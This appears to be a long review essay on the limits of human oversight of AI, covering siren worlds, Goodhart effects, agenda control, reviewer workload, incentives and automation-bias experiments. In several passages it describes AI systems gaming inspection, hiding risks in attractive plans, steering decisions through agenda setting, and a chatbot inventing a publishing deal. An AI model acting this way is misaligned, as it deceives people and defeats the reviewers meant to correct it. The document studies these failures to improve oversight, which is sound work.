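Armstrong proposes searching less hard. People could choose at random among the worlds that meet a reasonable standard, or take the first one they find. They could also restrict the candidates, for example to the 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible futures that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which stocks to buy or which charities to support. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a siren. A search through 33.6 million candidates would find about 34 acceptable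 worlds, with roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance of including a siren. A search through a thousand trillion would include about a thousand sirens.

The restricted search is safe only if sirens turn up by chance, so Armstrong adds the condition that none of the decisions leads to an AI that is trying to pass inspection. One commenter argued that nobody could be sure this condition was met. Buying shares in a small AI company might lead, years later, to a powerful AI that exists only in the futures where people bought the shares. That AI would have a reason to make its future look attractive to the inspectors. Another commenter pointed out that worlds run by an AI with almost the right goals might look excellent and be more common than those run by an AI with exactly the right goals. Choosing at random among acceptable-looking worlds would then often produce a bad one. Both objections challenge the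 assumption that sirens are rare, on which the remedy depends.

Other commenters doubted the argument itself. One asked why anyone would let an AI they didn't trust design futures, and why anyone who did trust the AI wouldn't just ask it what is good. Armstrong accepted this as another reason not to use such an AI. Another commenter thought that good things tend to go together, so a world with few abortions would probably also have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong replied that this doesn't have to hold at the extreme, because the world with the fewest abortions might have no conceptions, or no people.

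### What selection on a flawed measure costs

Even if much of Armstrong's argument is right, the best-looking option may still be a better choice than a random one, depending on the errors made in inspecting the options.

Suppose each option has a true value V, and the reviewer sees V + E, where E is an error unrelated to V. If both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then on average half of any apparent value is real:

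$$E[\,V \mid V+E=x\,] = \frac{x}{2}$$

The best-looking of 1,000 options has an average apparent value of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. The reviewer will be disappointed but still better off than with a random option, which is worth 0 on average. A reviewer who could see true values would choose an option worth about 3.2 on average. If the inspection errors are three times as spread out, the best-looking option appears to be worth about 10.2 on average but is really worth about 1.0.

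The result is very different if the errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve. The last column of the table uses a standard example, the Cauchy distribution, scaled so that half of all errors fall between -1 and 1.

| Number of options | Apparent value of the best-looking (bell-curve errors) | Its true value (bell-curve errors) | Its true value (heavy-tailed errors) |
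|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | about 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | about 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | about 0.006 |

A longer search finds better options when the errors in apparent value follow a bell curve, but when the errors are heavy-tailed, a search through 1,000 options does worse than a search through ten. This is because the option that looks best among the 1,000 is almost always the one with the largest error. Its apparent value is typically in the hundreds, but it is worth hardly more than an option picked at random.

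*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines this problem in the training of language models. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.) Developers often train a model to earn a reward learned from human judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The paper shows that, if the errors in the reward have light tails, the best models under a looser penalty can achieve arbitrarily high true value. If the errors have heavy tails, some models earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. Other models also score well, and the course of training affects which kind emerges. Developers can prevent the problem by using a reward that has an upper limit or light-tailed errors.

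"Catastrophic" here means that the gain disappears. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that errors unrelated to true value do not lead to unlimited harm. Harm becomes likely when making an option look better also makes it worse. Suppose a system has ten hours to prepare a report. An hour of research adds 1 to both true and apparent quality, while an hour of polishing adds 2 to apparent quality alone. The best-looking report scores 20 for apparent quality and contains no research. Similarly, if not mentioning a risk makes a plan more attractive, selection favours plans with hidden risks, a small-scale version of Armstrong's siren world.

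The number of options a system presents is a poor guide to how strongly it selected them. Three plans shown to a reviewer may be the three most attractive of a thousand drafts. The reviewer would need to know how many drafts the system discarded, and by what standard, to judge how far to discount the plans' appeal.

### What a good track record reveals

People often trust an adviser because its past recommendations match what they would have chosen. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) examines when such a match shows that an AI shares a person's preferences. In the paper's model, the AI has a fixed ranking of all the options but may misread the menu. It may overlook an option or add one that isn't there, as when a user asks for a paper from the economics literature and gets one from a political science journal. The AI recommends the option it ranks highest among those it thinks are on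 the menu, and the user sees only the recommendation.

Suppose a client prefers supplier A to B and B to C. The AI recommends A whenever A is on the menu and B otherwise, so its advice matches the client's preferences on every menu with two or three suppliers. It errs only when C is the sole supplier on the menu, because it still recommends B. The AI may rank C last, or it may rank C first but never recognise it as an option. We can't tell which is true from any record of its recommendations. If the AI does rank C first, an update that corrected its reading of the menu would make it start giving bad advice.

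Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer cannot learn anything about an AI's ranking of the options just by checking that it always recommends something on the menu, because the AI could be ignoring different options each time. The observer can work out the whole ranking if adding options to a menu also never makes the AI overlook one it had noticed before. In that case, if the AI ever picks A when B is available, it never picks B when A is available, which is a standard test of rationality.

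The proofs assume that the observer knows what the AI would recommend from every possible menu, and ten options give 1,023 menus. A reviewer who sees only the menus the system selected has much weaker evidence.

### Groups that vote on somebody else's agenda

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of decisions made by groups such as committees, courts and electorates, to track how much control over a decision humans keep. Moon and Boudreaux start from the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

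In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all entirely human. If AI systems take two of the five seats, there are still ten, but only one is entirely human. Six contain two people and one AI, and three contain one person and two AIs. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. They also describe human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the committee shrinks to three people, any two can decide. At the extreme, a single minimal coalition decides everything, which they treat as the point of irreversibility.

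Their remaining mechanism, agenda control, leaves the voting members in place. For example, three people may have to choose among plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In votes between two plans, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two votes to one. An AI that only schedules the votes can therefore decide the result, even though people cast every vote and each winner has a real majority. If it puts A against B first, C wins the final vote. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. An AI can also leave a plan off the agenda, or give a case a score that settles it before an official sees it, as has happened in disputes that reached the courts.

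In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded. Boudreaux suggests watching for warning signs in measures such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI handles.

The setter model shows why override rates are hard to interpret. A system that knows what the reviewer will accept never proposes anything else, so the reviewer never overrides it. The rate is zero whether the system proposes the reviewer's ideal of 50 or gets them to accept 80. Asking reviewers what they would choose before showing them the proposal would be more informative. Boudreaux does something similar by setting out ideas before asking an AI model anything.

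Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. This would limit how many seats AI systems could take, but it would not protect the three people voting on A, B and C, because their committee is already entirely human. They need control over the agenda, including the right to add a plan and change the order of the votes.

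### When the menu changes what people want

In the models so far, people's preferences are fixed, but a system may be able to change them. In the email example, with the default at 20, the system would only have to move the reviewer's ideal from 50 to 55 to get its own ideal of 90 approved.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) examines choices that people face before they know what they want, such as choosing a career. Ji adapts the idea of "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they face a life-changing decision that may be irreversible, knowing that it closes off other lives. This is more demanding than picking an option from a list. People can also drift into a new life through small steps without realising that they are committing themselves. Or they can convert, which in Ji's account of AI means taking on a future as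 their own before they have had room to test or contest it. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting and converting look like opting, even when people have plenty of options.

One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. This case involves plain falsehood, which existing criticisms of AI already cover. An example that fits the argument better is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree was supposed to lead to. A reviewer checking the advice given to the student at the time would have found no false statement in it.

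Ji also criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. A judge or recruiter may use sound judgement in making a decision while the person it affects has no chance to question how the system framed the choice.

Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people want, but sees a distinctive danger in how quickly AI can turn a vague interest into a finished plan, before the person has tried it out or talked it over with others. This claim is difficult to test. Ji acknowledges that people may love a career they drifted into or regret one they chose, so later satisfaction cannot show whether someone really chose. Ji doesn't offer another measure.

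Ji proposes that AI systems should state what they can't predict and which values their recommendations assume, and should allow for differences in people's circumstances. Institutions, in Ji's proposal, should record the assumptions behind a recommendation, keep alternatives visible until people commit themselves, and help them return to paths they gave up because of bad advice. In the setter model's terms, being able to return improves the default, because people can refuse the next proposal without being stuck where the last one left them. This matters most to people with little money and few other advisers, for whom one bad recommendation can use up the time or eligibility that another path required.

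## Formal models of reviewer workload and effort

Most of the models so far assume that the reviewer has as much time as each decision needs. That assumption can fail with fast AI agents. If an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, it creates 100 minutes of work every hour. A single reviewer could keep up only by cutting the time per action to 18 seconds. Fifty such agents propose 10,000 actions an hour, which at 30 seconds per action would take about 83 reviewers working without breaks.

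### Queues and deadlines

A team with enough hours in the day can still answer too late, because requests don't arrive evenly. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, models escalation (sending an action to a reviewer instead of letting it run) as a queue. Suppose there are n reviewers who each handle μ requests an hour on average, and λ requests arrive per hour at random times. The average wait before a review starts is

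$$W = \frac{P(\text{wait})}{n\mu - \lambda}$$

where P(wait) is the chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy. The lower line is the team's spare capacity, so the wait grows steeply as that approaches zero. The table applies the model to one reviewer who can handle 120 requests an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait | Requests that wait over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
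| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds | almost none |
| 96 | 80% | 2 minutes | 1.5% |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 12% |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes | 35% |
| 120 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | eventually almost all |

Large teams keep waits shorter, because a reviewer is usually about to finish. If 84 reviewers shared the 10,000 hourly actions of fifty agents, the average wait would be only about 40 seconds. But each reviewer would be busy more than 99% of the time, and the model doesn't include any effect of that workload on their speed.

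Besanson compares the wait for approval with the time people have before an action becomes harder to undo. If the wait is longer, the approval comes too late to matter, and the organisation has to add reviewers, change what it escalates or block that type of action. Besanson's design also refuses any action that nobody can review in time. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager and then counts as refused. Letting overdue orders through would remove the check just when the office is busiest. But refusing them means that if a reviewer gets 200 requests an hour and can answer 120, at least 80 will be refused without review, however good the reviewer is.

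When requests exceed what the reviewers can handle, the organisation can also slow or pause the agents, or add reviewers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest these measures in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

### One answer for many steps

Merging decisions saves far more time. If the 10,000 actions form one plan, the reviewer answers once instead of 10,000 times. But a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, the amount of information in a reply when yes and no are equally likely, so merging reduces the most the reviewer can convey from 10,000 bits to one. Predictable answers carry less. If a reviewer says yes 97% of the time, each answer carries about 0.19 bits on average.

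A reviewer who can only approve or reject a whole plan can't separate its good steps from its bad ones. If each step in a 10,000-step plan has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about 63% of plans contain at least one harmful step. Even a reviewer who spots every harmful step must either reject most plans, each with thousands of good steps, or let some harm through. If they could answer step by step, they would reject an average of one step per plan. A comment such as "leave out step 4,112" restores much of that control, because picking one step out of 10,000 conveys about 13 bits of information.

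The law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, puts this limit in general terms. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A regulator, such as a thermostat or a reviewer, meets various disturbances and chooses a response to each. Variety is the number of different possibilities, here measured in bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

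$$V(\text{outcomes}) \ge V(\text{disturbances}) - V(\text{responses}) - K$$

where K is the variety that the surroundings absorb without any action by the regulator. Suppose a plan can go wrong in sixteen ways (4 bits), each with its own remedy. A reviewer with two responses (1 bit) can't reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than eight (3 bits). To get the one outcome they want every time, they would need sixteen responses, or automatic safeguards that absorb the other 3 bits.

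*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, connects this law to practitioners' conclusion that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents. These practitioners would have machines handle the variety while people set the boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences.

A yes-or-no decision can still be useful despite the law of requisite variety. The calculation assumes that two different faults lead to different outcomes if the reviewer responds to them in the same way, but a refusal can turn all sixteen faults into one outcome, in which nothing runs. Principia Cybernetica Web makes a similar point about a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease its random movements but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns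 that treating it as an empirical truth can lead designers to miss options.

One bit can therefore be enough if it stops everything and stopping is safe, or if the plan is simple to check. For example, a plan to rename one field in 10,000 files has 10,000 steps but follows one rule, so the reviewer can approve it after reading the rule and seeing an automatic test pass on every file. If the edits were unrelated, the reviewer would have to check each one.

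The power to stop things is still a narrow kind of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so a person who can only refuse may prevent harm without achieving anything. The paper also treats control as depending on how often someone can intervene and whether they use that power. A reviewer who never reads the plans formally has two responses but in practice has only one. Another result from cybernetics, by Roger Conant and Ashby, is that every good regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. A reviewer can answer with one keystroke but may need hours to learn enough to choose the right answer, and has to decide whether that effort is worthwhile.

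### Why a rational reviewer stops checking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A correct result earns a reward and a wrong one brings a penalty. Call the sum of the two the stakes, S. The AI is right with probability P(AI), and the person, if they do the work, with probability P(H). The work costs them effort worth k. Accepting is then worth P(AI) × S minus the penalty, while doing the work is worth P(H) × S minus the penalty and minus k. The person does best to accept when

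$$P(\text{AI}) \ge P(\text{H}) - \frac{k}{S}$$

Suppose a loan officer who works through an application is right 95% of the time, and the AI is right 90% of the time. A right decision is worth $20 more than a wrong one, and the officer's effort costs $2. Doing the work would add five percentage points of accuracy, worth only $1, so the officer should accept the AI's answer. The same is true as long as the AI is right at least 85% of the time, because the gain from doing the work is then at most $2. The officer accepts the answer knowing that the AI is less accurate, and not because of bias or fatigue.

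Checking for rare errors is even less rewarding. Suppose an AI makes one error in 1,000 proposals, an error costs $500, and a check that takes $1 of effort has an 80% chance of catching it. The expected gain from checking is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 500 \times 0.8 = 0.40$$

or $0.40 for $1 of effort. Checking would pay only if the AI erred more than once in 400 proposals, or if an error cost more than $1,250.

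Skipping the check is sensible if $500 is the whole loss. It becomes a problem when reviewers bear only part of the loss. If an error costs a customer $50,000, a check is worth $40 to the customer and the reviewer together, but a reviewer who would lose only $500 in pay or reputation still gains only $0.40 from it. More training wouldn't change this calculation unless it made checking easier or more accurate.

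Reviewers may also misjudge how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time between doing each project well and completing more projects. A more capable AI always improves their joint performance if the worker judges it accurately. But a worker who overrates the AI cuts their own effort too much, and over some range a better AI then makes the joint performance worse.

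The checking example shows how this can happen. Suppose the AI errs once in 100 proposals but the reviewer believes it errs once in 200. The reviewer checks, and the average cost per proposal is $2, with $1 from effort and $1 from missed errors. A new version errs once in 200, but the reviewer believes it errs once in 500 and stops checking. The cost rises to $2.50, although the AI is twice as reliable. A reviewer with accurate beliefs would have kept checking, at a cost of $1.50.

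Even a reviewer with accurate beliefs about the AI stops checking once it errs less than once in 400 proposals. The rate of errors that get through then jumps from about one in 2,000 to one in 400. The combined loss from errors and effort doesn't jump, because the reviewer saves the effort of checking. But someone who cares only about errors, such as a patient, is worse off than before the AI improved.

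Qi and Wang also find that when a worker underrates the AI, better systems still bring gains, but more slowly. Correcting the worker's mistake may even lower the firm's profit, because the worker's extra care can benefit the firm.

### Paying people to check

If checking takes more effort than it is worth to the reviewer, the employer can pay for that effort. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who do the work themselves and get it right. A bonus of k divided by P(H), about $2.11 for the loan officer, removes the advantage of accepting a less accurate AI's answer. An employer would have to estimate k and P(H), which vary by person and task.

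Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or made their own choice. One group earned 6p for every correct result. A second group earned 3p for every correct result, plus a 3p bonus if they had made the choice themselves. A third group also earned 3p for every correct result, plus a 6p bonus if they had made the choice themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

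| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tended to beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image mostly changed what people claimed to be doing. They often chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer, and some said they did so for the money. The targeted bonus improved accuracy where human judgement was most useful, but it slowed people down, so they probably finished with slightly fewer correct answers than the group with no bonus. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, in a task far simpler than reviewing an agent's work.

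Paying for correct results becomes much more expensive as the AI improves. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human–AI contracting paradox. Suppose the employer in the earlier example pays a fixed sum for every correct final result. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by only 80% of the AI's error rate, so to make $1 of effort worthwhile, the payment has to be $125 if the AI errs once in 100 proposals and $1,250 if it errs once in 1,000. The reviewer also collects this payment almost every time, mostly for results the AI got right without help.

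According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond simple payments. If pay depends linearly on accuracy and workers are risk-neutral, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under any other rule based only on the accuracy of the results, including random spot checks of ordinary tasks and comparisons with other workers' answers, the pay needed also grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proven minimum for these more general rules can grow much more slowly, though, because for risk-neutral workers it is proportional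 to the logarithm of 1/p. Going from one error in 1,000 to one in a million doubles that minimum, whereas the minimum for linear pay rises 1,000-fold.

The proof also assumes that pay can't be negative. Fining reviewers $1,250 for each missed error would give them the same reason to check, and the expected fine would be only $0.25 per proposal, but few reviewers could afford to work on those terms.

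The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If 5% of the proposals in the earlier example contain planted errors, a bonus of $25 makes checking worthwhile:

$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times 25 = 1$$

The employer pays an average of $1 per proposal whether the AI's own error rate is one in 100 or one in a million. The worker can't tell which tasks contain planted errors, so they have a reason to check every task.

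| The AI errs once in | Payment needed for each correct result | Bonus needed for each planted error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $12.50 | $25 |
| 100 | $125 | $25 |
| 1,000 | $1,250 | $25 |
| 10,000 | $12,500 | $25 |

An employer can plant errors by altering the AI's answers or by reusing mistakes it really made. Altering answers is easier, but workers may learn to recognise the altered ones. Real mistakes look natural, but there are few to reuse if the AI is very reliable. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data, and estimated that it could cut the cost of reaching a given statistical precision by 70% to 80%. However, the workers in those tests were simulated and responded to payments exactly as the model assumes.

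The scheme would also have to penalize false alarms to suit approval decisions. Workers in the model earn the bonus by supplying the correct answer, but a reviewer who only approves or rejects could earn every bonus by rejecting everything. With 5% planted errors and an AI that errs once in 1,000 proposals, planted errors would outnumber real ones by about fifty to one, which gives even an honest reviewer a reason to reject more readily. Planted errors also take time to review, so the fifty agents at the start of this section would need about 88 reviewers instead of 83.

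Making the AI's errors more predictable would help without planting any errors. Wharton reports that organisations benefit when an AI is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others. Suppose the AI still errs once in 1,000 proposals overall, but every error falls within a recognisable 1% of proposals. One in ten proposals in that group is then wrong, so checking one is worth $40 instead of $0.40, and the reviewer can ignore the other 99%.

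### How many actions to escalate

When a reviewer's attention is limited, sending them more actions can let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a filter that scores a coding agent's actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to the reviewer. The simulation used 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, such as a command that looks destructive but only deletes files the developer can reinstall. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous.

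The simulated reviewer's reliability depends on how many actions they have already seen. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Their reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

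| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy escalates 80 of the 125 actions, and about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones get through. If the filter escalates everything, about 47 get through. Escalating too many actions uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless ones before the dangerous ones arrive, but escalating too few lets dangerous actions run without review.

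Reviewers do tire over a session, but Turan assumed the simulation's values for capacity, the rate of decline and the floor without measuring any reviewers. If reliability never fell, escalating everything would always let the fewest dangerous actions through. The simulation therefore shows that the best level of escalation can be below 100%, but a real team can't use the 64% figure to estimate its own limit. A more accurate filter would also change the result, because it could let more safe actions run without missing dangerous ones.

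The labels are uncertain too. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had three language models label the same actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. These results show that the labels are open to dispute, but personas played by language models can't establish how much human reviewers would disagree.

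The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions, any extra escalated actions would come last and couldn't reduce the attention given to the rest. Escalating more would then never do harm in this model, because even the exhausted reviewer catches one in five dangerous actions, and those that run without review are never caught. A reviewer can sort a batch of finished work this way, but it's much harder with an agent that needs an answer before it can take its next step.

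## Experiments on approving or rejecting a single AI proposal

The models discussed so far rely on assumed error rates, which experiments can measure. In most of these experiments, a person sees a case and an AI's answer, then makes the final decision. This is close to reviewing a single proposal, although participants can often substitute their own answer.

### How people and AI perform together

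Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision.

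Much depended on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat them both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments produced both patterns, using the same procedure and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
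| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, participants saw the AI's answer every time and could have scored 73% by copying it. They scored 69% because they replaced more right answers than wrong ones, so blind trust can't explain the loss. With the birds, participants could tell much better when the AI was wrong. It made 27 errors in every 100 pictures, and their changes fixed at least 17 of them.

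The same reasoning applies to other decisions where people could accept the AI's answer. A reviewer who accepts everything performs as well as the AI, so the combination can do worse than the AI alone only if the reviewer rejects good answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. That fits the off-switch models, in which a reviewer who makes too many errors lowers the value of the outcome. But these experiments mostly measure average performance, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects ten harmless answers and stops one disaster would score badly, even though they might still be worth having.

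A second meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers experiments with generative AI. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 run includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. People with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

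Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow that last comparison, because few experimenters also tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI agent checked more.

Neither average is a good prediction for a particular workplace, because results varied widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the first meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. The task also matters. In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI led to losses when people chose from a fixed set of answers, as they do at an approval prompt (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average was a gain of 0.19, though there were too few data to rule out zero.

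### When the advice is wrong

A reviewer is most useful when the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases is a poor measure of performance in those cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested such cases directly. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the original suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

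Physicians who received the original suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed suggestions lowered scores even though some physicians never looked at them.

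The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. Other experiments have made that comparison. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosing cases on which the AI was inaccurate were right 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time with the AI's advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved accuracy and incorrect advice lowered it below its unaided level.

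Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

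Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate regardless of the label. Anchoring would explain this just as well as automation bias does, since any answer can pull a person's judgement towards it. If anchoring contributes, warning reviewers about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem.

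Planted errors may also mislead people more often than an AI's natural errors do. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of those 120, but they had switched from a correct diagnosis in only 12. In the other 81, they had not reached the correct diagnosis without the AI either.

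An experimenter can plant an error in a case that most doctors would get right, but an AI's own errors tend to occur in cases that are hard for everyone. The pathologists rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, but they also rarely corrected the AI's wrong ones. Making them more independent of the AI would have helped with at most 12 of the 93 shared errors. Catching the rest would have required a reviewer who knew something that both the AI and the pathologist had missed.

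### What makes reviewers more or less willing to reject

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how task design affects people's willingness to reject an AI's suggestions. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables each of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted but the researchers had actually prepared. The workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect.

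Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. Some workers had to correct each figure they rejected, while others did not. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were correct.

Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, whether the figures were wrong or correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra effort seems to have moved the workers' criterion, with little effect on their sensitivity. Many approval prompts also make rejecting take more effort than approving. A developer can approve a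 command with one keystroke, but often has to explain what the agent should do instead when refusing one.

The first three figures and the bonus made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most workers had little chance of winning it, so this is weak evidence against paying reviewers to be careful. The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on correct ones, so they do not seem to have slowed down when something was wrong.

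Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI rejected more figures, including correct ones, and were more accurate overall. Recruiting sceptics as reviewers on this evidence would be risky, because most of the figures that counted towards the result were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong proposals and 30% of good ones, while a more trusting colleague rejects 55% and 20%. If four in every seven proposals are wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the colleague 66%. If only one in 100 is wrong, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the colleague is right 80% of the time. The sceptic would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong proposal did much more harm than rejecting a good one.

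The threshold can also move during a session. In the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, an AI's recommendation lowered people's threshold by 0.19 standard deviations on its own and by 0.34 with an explanation. In both of these groups, the threshold also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, which didn't happen among people who worked alone or only explored the evidence. Benk and Miller describe the recommendation as a "moving anchor". However, only the first ten puzzles included feedback, so the drift may depend partly on the loss of feedback.

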